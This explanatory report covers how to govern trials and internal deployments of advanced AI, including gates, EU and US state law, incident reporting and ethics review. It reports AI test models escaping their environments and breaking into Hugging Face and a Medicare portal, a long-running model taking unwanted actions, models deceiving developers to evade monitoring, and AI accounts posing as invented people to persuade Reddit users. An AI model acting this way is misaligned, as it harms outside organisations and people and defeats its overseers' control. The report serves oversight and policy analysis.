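# Governing risk during experimental and limited deployments of advanced AI

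## What a trial of an AI system is and why it needs its own safeguards

A trial of an AI system is any use of it on real tasks or real people in which its makers or overseers limit the users, time or powers so that they can learn from it. Suppose a company has built but not yet released an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software. The company lets 200 employees use the agent for a month and gives the agent permission to read their email and run code on their computers. The company wants to learn whether the agent saves time, what mistakes it makes and whether it is fit to sell. Meanwhile, the agent handles real messages and files.

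Trials like this fall between laboratory testing and commercial release. A faulty system in a laboratory usually harms little outside it. Once a product is on sale, customers complain about it, journalists write about it and regulators have powers over it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces gaps in recent AI law to lawmakers' assumption, inherited from product regulation, that risk comes from use outside the company. Duties therefore begin when a product enters the market. That assumption does not fit the month-long trial with 200 employees, which takes place before then.

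Exposure means how many people, tasks and systems a trial can affect, for how long and with what powers. In the example, it extends beyond the 200 employees. If each employee corresponds with 50 different people outside the company, the agent may read messages from 10,000 outsiders. An agent that can only draft replies exposes those outsiders to less risk than one that can send them, and code confined to one laptop can do less damage than code on a server that the whole company shares.

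A gate is a decision point that a system must pass, on stated evidence, before its use begins or expands. Before giving any employee access, the company might require the agent to complete a thousand practice tasks without deleting a file it should have kept. It might set a harder test before giving 2,000 employees access. A stopping rule is a condition, set before the trial, under which the company pauses or ends it. For example, the company might cut off everyone's access the first time the agent sends a confidential file to an outsider. The company should write the rule early because by the third week staff may depend on the agent and managers may have promised a launch date. People in that position find reasons to treat an incident as a one-off.

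### The usual order of steps

Developers tend to widen the use of a new system in roughly this order, though many skip a step or run two at once.

| Step | Who is exposed | What the system may do | Who can see what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed testing | Nobody outside, if containment holds | Set tasks in a test environment, a computer system closed off from others | The developer's researchers and any testers they invite |
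| Internal deployment | Employees, and people whose data they handle | Real work, often with access to company code and messages | The developer, which decides what to tell others |
| Pilot | Selected customers or sites, and the people they serve | The tasks that the developer and customer agree on | The developer and the customer, each in part |
| Testing under a regulator | The people and sites that the test plan covers | Whatever the regulator's terms allow | The developer and the regulator |
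| Staged release | A growing share of the public | The product's functions, sometimes in a weaker version first | The developer, users, researchers, the press and competitors |

Closed testing is preparation for a trial, since the tasks are exercises. The move from these exercises to real work can be abrupt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different protections for research, internal use and outside use. According to a Japanese news account of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because it cannot yet count on a model's training alone to prevent harm. When staff begin to use the model for their jobs, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and requires a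 safety review of both the model and its safeguards first.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work only inside the organisation that developed it. It can last a long time. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define internal deployment by the task. They count a model as internally deployed when its developer uses it for privileged work, such as AI research or the upkeep of training systems, even if customers can buy the same model. This wider definition makes sense because a model on public sale may have far greater powers inside the company than any customer gives it, and releasing the model does not reduce those powers.

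Outsiders see little of how developers use AI systems internally before release. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal product, unlike a released one, doesn't generate user reports, press coverage or scrutiny by competitors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) likewise says that current outside checks largely cannot reach internal use before release. Outsiders have since gained some access. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside groups evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Both arrangements still depend on the developer, since Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in the Californian law, and OpenAI's assessors have access because the company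 agreed to it.

A pilot gives selected outside users or sites access to the system before general use. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google did something similar in September 2026, when it restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, instead of releasing it to the public. A developer may see less of a pilot than of its own staff's use, because the customer holds many of the records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers disclosures in which IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, acknowledge that they lack information about how much their customers use the models and for what.

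Some products also pass through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator supervises the testing of new products and often offers guidance or relief from some rules. This lets a body with legal powers watch the trial while it runs, as has long happened in medicine. Kwon and Casper contrast American drug makers, who must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, with AI developers, most of whose disclosure duties begin when they release a system externally.

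Staged release then widens access gradually. Google describes a sequence that may run from internal testing to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of its users, with countries and languages added in phases and further tests before anyone under 18 gets access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the option of first releasing a version that is weaker or has fewer tools, and using the time before the full version is released to look for misuse and check whether the safeguards work. This early testing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore favours widening access gradually before full release, while developers can still adjust their safeguards.

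Some systems may never be released to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future top models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### How internal deployment differs from release

Stix and colleagues give the fullest account of why that is so in a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In its summary of the report, Apollo Research lists the distinguishing features as lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

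A system used inside the company that developed it may have fewer safeguards than its public version. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want its full ability have a reason to loosen them. Fear of losing customers also pushes a company to make its public product safe, and that pressure is weaker when the users are its own employees. An internal system may also have wider permissions. It might read the company's code, write parts of the software that trains the next model, and run what it has written.

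Stix and colleagues call this part of their account speculative because outsiders could see so little in 2025. Later evidence is mixed. Kwon and Casper also describe internal use of helpful-only models, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public, and monitors all internal use of its frontier models. Companies can therefore choose whether to lower safeguards, which is a good reason to examine that choice at a gate.

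Privileged access to the system before outsiders can use it may extend to the whole company, a few teams, or only the chief executive and a handful of others. An employee who can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, could direct the system to serve their own interests. Giving fewer people access reduces the number who could misuse the system, but also the number who might notice misuse. Other AI systems can be users too. An agent that hands tasks to a second agent widens the trial's exposure, even though the list of participants stays the same.

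Privileged application concerns what insiders use the system for. Stix and colleagues describe a range from help with everyday queries, through work that a person then builds on, to a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions on whole projects. At an AI company, the most valuable project is developing better AI, and mistakes in that work can spread. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model (one whose goals depart from its developers' intentions) or a tampered one could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the data that trains its successors. A few hundred researchers with such a system can therefore pose a danger that a much larger number of people with a chatbot do not, which makes the number of users a poor measure of exposure.

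### Why limits make a trial safer and less informative

The obvious response to all this is to keep trials small. Suppose each of the 200 employees gives the agent ten tasks on each of twenty working days, which makes 40,000 tasks. Suppose also that the agent makes some grave mistake, such as wiping a shared folder, once in every 100,000 tasks on average. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the trial brings the mistake to light at least once is

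1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33%.

Cutting the trial to 20 employees reduces the expected number of such mistakes tenfold, from 0.4 to 0.04. The chance of discovering the problem falls almost as much, to about 4%. If a million people then adopt the agent and use it at the same rate, it will make the mistake about a hundred times a day.

Limiting an agent's powers also limits what a trial can reveal, and adding participants does not make up for this. If the agent may draft emails but not send them, the trial cannot show what happens when it sends one to the wrong person, however many employees take part. The company can reduce this conflict between safety and learning by limiting the damage from each mistake without reducing the number of tasks. It can keep backups, or have a person confirm every deletion and record the ones that person refuses. The refused deletions are useful evidence, but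 they come from a supervised agent, and customers may want one that works unattended.

A restricted trial can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a company's account of its own model, and a few weeks without a serious breach is a short record. Still, the failures surfaced because the trial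 allowed long stretches of real work. Limiting every session to ten minutes would have been safer at the time, but OpenAI would probably have learned much less.

The conflict is harder because the company must set its first limits when it knows least about the system. Much of what it will learn comes from the use it is about to allow. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover some abilities, including harmful ones, only through employees' daily work. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, helps to show what a decision is based on. But it cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that it may create a false sense of safety. The system may also change during the trial. Kwon and Casper observe that developers can continuously retrain internal systems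 and connect them to new tools, without the fixed versions that customers demand, so evidence from the first week may no longer apply by the sixth. These are reasons to start with low exposure and widen it through several gates, each tied to a particular version and set of permissions.

### Who can come to harm

The employees in the example are participants. The agent might lose their work or reveal a private message to a colleague. But they at least know about the trial, and can report a problem or, if their employer allows it, stop using the agent.

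People who write to the 200 employees are bystanders who never agreed to take part in the trial. A customer who writes to one of them about an illness does not know that an experimental agent may read the message. Even closed testing can harm bystanders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models in its internal cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Asking participants for consent does not protect bystanders, who depend on limits to what the system can reach and on somebody watching for effects outside the trial.

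A weak trial can also cause harm later, by justifying wide use. The 200 employees may finish their month without an incident because they were skilled, careful and few, and the company may take that as proof that the agent is ready for everyone. Such misjudgements appear to be common. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat in which roughly 42% to 52% of firms that test before release had, within the past year, shipped an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and later failed in use. These percentages count firms with at least one such failure, not the share of AI products that fail, and they cover internal tests of every kind, not only trials with real users. In the October 2026 survey, about half of the failures that testing missed reached customers. Such harm does not appear in the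 records of the trial that led to it, and it may affect far more people than took part.

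## Finding out which laws cover the trial

Before its 200 employees start using the email agent, the company has to work out whether the trial counts as research or as use, and whether it has put the agent into service in the legal sense. It must also find out whom to tell and what to report if the trial goes wrong. The answers differ between the European Union and the American states, and lawyers dispute several of them. Most of the duties described here fall on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so for a retailer trying out a small tool of its own, data protection and employment law will usually matter more.

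### Research or use

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", for as long as that remains its only purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities before the provider (the Act's word for the developer) places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

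Kwon and Casper read Article 2(6) narrowly. On their reading, the exemption would cover, for example, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the misbehaviour. Using AI to speed up the development of a commercial model would not qualify, because that research serves a product. The email agent clearly falls outside the exemption, since the company means to sell it.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Some of the Act's provisions seem to concern every internal use and others only AI research, so the Act may treat an agent that answers email differently from one that helps train the next model.

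### Whether the company has put the agent into service

If Article 2(6) does not apply, the company has only the temporary protection of Article 2(8), and it needs to know when that ends. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use to a deployer, or for "own use" in the Union, for its intended purpose. Suppose some of the 200 employees work in Dublin. On the reading Kwon and Casper favour, a rehearsal with invented messages would still be testing, but the company puts the agent into service on the first morning that it handles those employees' real mail.

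A trial of this kind is both work and a test, because the people the employees correspond with receive real replies, whatever the company learns from the trial. That makes it difficult for the company to argue that the agent's intended purpose is to serve customers and that its own staff are only testing it.

The Act also regulates systems and models separately. The agent is a system built on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, and the duties on such models begin when the provider places them on the market. The Act's scope article covers putting systems into service but doesn't mention putting models into service. To address this, Kwon and Casper cite Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles. Under that recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on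 the market. Internal use nearly always involves connecting a model to tools and company software, so most models used inside a company would be covered.

Recital 97 also says that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose agent reads mail from 10,000 outsiders would find it hard to meet the condition about rights. Under the same recital, models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, so a company that relied on the exception could lose in court, as could a regulator that relied on the rule for systemic-risk models. For a model in that class, it is prudent to assume that the duties begin with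 its first real task.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet those duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Kwon and Casper identify two weaknesses in how the code covers internal use. First, signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could classify its offices as a low-risk setting and apply lighter safeguards there. Second, signatories owe a detailed report on a model to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, only when they place the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's procedures.

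### Tests on people in real-world conditions

The Act has stricter rules for some trials of systems that are not yet on the market. Suppose the company lets the agent sort real job applications. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and Article 60 sets conditions for testing such a system in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. Where national law allows, 30 days without an answer counts as approval. The test may last six months, and the provider may extend it by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and fix the problem at once. If it cannot, it must suspend the test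 until the problem is fixed, or end the test.

Article 61 requires the job applicants to consent freely before they take part, after learning what the test is for, how long it lasts and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police and similar bodies may skip consent where asking for it would make the test impossible. These duties apply in addition to any research ethics rules.

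Together, the two articles provide a legal model for a well-run trial, with a plan, an outside approver, a time limit and a way to undo mistakes. But they apply only to listed high-risk uses. The same agent answering ordinary email needs no approved plan, even if it reads messages from far more people than there are applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing parts of these rules and postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems, so a company should plan from the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

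### The dispute over tests that got out

In summer 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. These cases are harder to bring under the Act than the email trial. The models were doing exercises rather than company business, so the "own use" argument is weaker, and whether the Act applies depends largely on whether Article 2(8) excludes such tests altogether.

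The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The code of practice and the sentence in Recital 97 about the most powerful models support this reading. The duty's purpose is another argument for it, since guarding against loss of control would achieve little if it began only after the stage when developers first find out what a model can do.

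The opposing argument relies on the Act's wording. Article 2(8) expressly mentions testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service, and that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. Those powers are also poorly suited to unreleased models. Since August 2026 the office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would have no effect if no customer had the model.

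The exclusion of real-world testing from Article 2(8) does not help the Commission's case because these tests, although they reached the real world, do not fit the Act's definition. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated setting, and the developers had planned to keep their tests inside one.

The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that the provider has released or later releases, because the lifecycle duties then apply to a model on the market, and weakest for a research model that never leaves the company. If that reading is right, the models that the Act covers least could include some that their developers consider too dangerous to sell.

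The Commission has not yet tested its position in a formal case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported its inquiries on 14 October. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Press reports of an "investigation" therefore describe a stage before formal proceedings.

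If the Commission proceeds, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory concerns how the companies prepared for the tests more than the tests themselves, but it still requires the duty to assess risk to apply during research, which is disputed.

### Internal use under the Californian and New York laws

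Part of this argument doesn't arise under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because both explicitly mention internal use. California enacted its law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the act into line with the Californian law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

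Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The main duties on internal use apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These duties concern only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. The laws do not address harms such as an agent forwarding an employee's medical letter to the wrong person.

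Letting employees use a model is not "deployment" under California's SB 53 or New York's law, because a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also excludes third-party access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, as does New York's law. A pilot that gives ten customers the agent mainly to get work done would therefore trigger the public transparency report required for deployment, but a pilot mainly for testing the agent may not.

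A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". In effect, the laws require a review before extensive internal use, but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could mean how long or how much staff use the model, how closely it is tied into other systems, or how far they rely on its output.

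Headcount would be a poor test, since a threshold might exclude six engineers who let an agent write most of the code for training the next model. A developer that wants its gate to work should instead define the word in its framework by what the system can reach and what depends on it. Both laws require a developer to comply with its own framework, which gives it some reason to write the definition carefully but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep it vague. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the penalty for failing to comply is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

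New York's law, like California's, also requires quarterly summaries of internal risk. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office in charge must agree to the change. Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so the public does not see them. New York also forbids a large developer to develop or operate such a model in the state before filing a statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

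### Pilots in US government agencies

Different rules apply when a US federal agency tries out a system. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Broadly, this is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

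The memorandum exempts pilots from these requirements on certain conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it and track it centrally. People who deal with the system must receive notice and, where possible, the chance to opt in. The agency must still apply the minimum safeguards wherever practicable.

This eases the conflict between safety and learning by accepting somewhat less protection for a few people for a short time. Its weak point is the word "practicable". A benefits office might argue that an appeals process is impracticable for a six-week pilot of a system that flags suspected fraud. But a claimant whose payment stops by mistake is harmed just as much in a pilot of a few hundred people as in a full rollout. The European condition that somebody must be able to reverse the system's decisions would protect that claimant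 more reliably.

### What to report when something goes wrong

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that a model has escaped from testing. The existing reporting duties come from the states and the EU.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above the computing threshold | Developers of models above the computing threshold |
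| What they must report | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline in the article on these models | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
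| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| When the duty began or begins | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

How a law defines a serious incident matters more than its reporting deadline. The EU's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves out OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it caused none of these harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include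 cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's conduct shows how much room the definition leaves companies to decide what to report. It reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A company in doubt has little to lose by reporting. The Commission has published a reporting template and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

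The American definition is even narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face case. Three of the definition's four categories do not apply because they require actual harm, such as bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly summary, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

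The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the case might meet the first condition, though the models may simply have used every available means to finish their task. It arguably meets the second, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. A regulator often cannot tell whether such conditions hold without the facts that a report would supply. Fischer and Presta found that, by the end of November 2026, no such incident had clearly qualified.

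These laws also do not ensure that victims learn of an incident quickly. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Data protection law may set deadlines where personal data are involved, but a company should decide before the trial who will contact affected outsiders and how soon.

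### An agent that changes every night

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: it is unclear when they cover internal use, they rely on occasional assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators lack the information to check what companies tell them. All three appear if a large developer with staff in Dublin and New York owns the email agent, assesses it on 1 January 2027, and then fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) every night on the day's work.

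The company can first dispute whether the rules on internal use apply. In New York it may argue that 200 users in a workforce of thousands is not extensive use. In Dublin it may argue that the agent is still in testing. Neither argument is absurd, and nothing in the trial may ever force the company to change its position, because staff start by trying the agent on a few messages and gradually come to rely on it, until months later the office cannot run without it.

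Even if the rules do apply, the January assessment soon goes out of date. Suppose the January version gets past a permission barrier in 2% of attempts in a test environment, and each night's training multiplies that rate by 1.03. After one night the rate is 2.06%, a change that anyone would call immaterial. By 31 March, after 89 nights, it is

2% × 1.03^89 ≈ 28%.

Under both state laws, the company's own framework sets the criteria for when a modified model requires new disclosures. A rule such as "reassess when the rate rises by a fifth" will never apply if the company compares each version with the one from the night before, but it will apply after seven nights if the company compares each version with the last one it assessed. Even then, a test of 1,000 attempts cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 2.4%. The company should therefore also limit the number of nights between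 full assessments, whatever the nightly results.

The European code relies more on events than on dates. Signatories must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains access to more tools. This rule would probably require an update when the company first lets the agent send mail unaided. It may well not require one for the 89 nights of training, because the provider decides whether its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined".

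The quarterly summary is due at the end of March. The company must summarise "any assessment", so if it has made none since January, New York may receive an accurate description of an agent that no longer exists. The state gets no underlying test data and, like California, cannot check the summary independently. Its register lists the developer but not the systems it runs. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper also examine, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself. But officials would first have to know whom to ask, and they would see no sign of a system used only internally. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not help either, because it applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody.

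Kwon and Casper used the texts as of January 2026, before any regulator had tried to enforce them against internal use. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that a regulator can demand details of internal tests. But the office sent those requests after both companies had disclosed their incidents publicly, which fits the view that regulators learn about failures but seldom about the work that leads up to them.

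### Proposals for reporting on internal use

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much outsiders could learn about risk from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and safeguard failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies the power to investigate and to decide what reports must contain, because current state laws require little more than a date and a short description.

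To keep the cost down, they suggest regular reports on unreleased models instead of a rush before each release. After an incident, a company would need to send only a brief notice until it had dealt with the problem. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. A company that has to report only on the assessments it makes can avoid reporting by assessing less.

That last proposal is directly relevant to the agent that changes every night, and it would work better if each summary also had to give the date and version of the system assessed, the number of changes since and any powers added. A company that runs its trial properly already has this information. The main objection to going further concerns research. Everyday experiments also produce surprises, and Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate work. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College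 Dublin, told Soares that the more important question is which powers could prevent such incidents. He said regulators should spell out the safeguards they may require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

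## Getting ethics review and consent

A company can obey every law described so far and still experiment on people who never agreed to it. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, mainly by asking participants for consent and by requiring a committee, called an ethics review board, to approve research with people before it starts. In the United States, research law mostly lets the company with the email agent decide for itself whether its trial needs consent or review.

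### Research and ordinary practice

In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men without treating them. After the scandal, Congress created a national commission, which wrote the Belmont Report (1979). The report still shapes American research ethics. It distinguishes research from practice by purpose. Treatment is practice when a doctor uses it only to help the patient and can reasonably expect it to work. An activity is research when it is designed to test a hypothesis and so add to "generalizable knowledge". The same phrase appears in the Common Rule, the federal regulation that turned the report's principles into duties.

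Under this definition, whether the trial is research depends on the company's intention. The month-long trial is a product test if the company runs it only to find out whether the agent is fit to sell, but it is research if the company's researchers plan from the start to publish a paper on how customers react to AI-written replies. In that case, the outsiders who receive the replies would probably count as research subjects along with the employees, because the researchers would be collecting information about them by interacting with them.

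Even a trial that meets the definition is usually not subject to the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. A company that funds its own trial doesn't have to follow the rule unless another law applies. Maryland, for instance, extends the federal rules to all research with people in the state, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them.

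A trial's purpose is a poor guide to its risks. A customer who writes about an illness faces the same exposure whether or not the company later publishes a paper. The Belmont Report partly addresses this problem. It says that newness alone doesn't make a procedure research, but that radically new procedures should be formally studied early on. It also says that any activity with an element of research should go through review. A company that followed this reasoning would seek review for an agent that reads strangers' mail, even though no regulation required it.

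The best-known dispute over this boundary is about an experiment Facebook ran on its users' emotions. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, and it hid posts at random from comparison groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

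The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, but Facebook did not add research to the uses listed in that policy until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but said the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook later introduced an internal review process for its research.

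Defenders of the experiment replied that Facebook constantly adjusts its feed to make people use it more without asking their consent, and that punishing the one test it published would teach companies to keep quiet. They were right that it is inconsistent to object only to the experiment, but that is as good an argument for reviewing risky product changes as for leaving experiments alone. The tiny average effect is not very reassuring either, because users with depression, who had no way to opt out, may have been affected more.

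### When researchers may go without consent

American rules allow a board to waive consent in limited circumstances. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* gives the older version of the criteria. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life, and the waiver must not harm people's rights and welfare. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers must give people further information afterwards where appropriate. The current Common Rule adds a fifth criterion for studies that use identifiable private information, which is that the researchers could not practicably use data without names attached. In 2023 the FDA adopted five matching criteria for clinical studies of minimal risk.

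The email trial would have difficulty qualifying for a waiver. The company can easily ask its 200 employees for consent, so it has no case for waiving theirs. Someone outside their reporting line should ask them and keep refusals confidential, since few people feel free to turn down their own manager. The outsiders are harder to reach, but the company has their addresses and could send each a notice. Whether the trial meets the minimal-risk criterion depends on what the agent can do. An agent that drafts replies for an employee to check might meet it, but one that reads medical letters and sends answers by itself probably would not.

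Researchers at the University of Zurich argued that consent would have made their study impossible. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. For personalised replies, one model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. For each discussion, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, a model ranked them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers measured success by "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view.

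The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 that the forum's moderators released, and found a claimed personal, professional or social identity in 43% of them. The invented people included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The prompt for profiling users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

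The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the study, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments anyway. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers never sought approval when they switched to replies tailored to each user.

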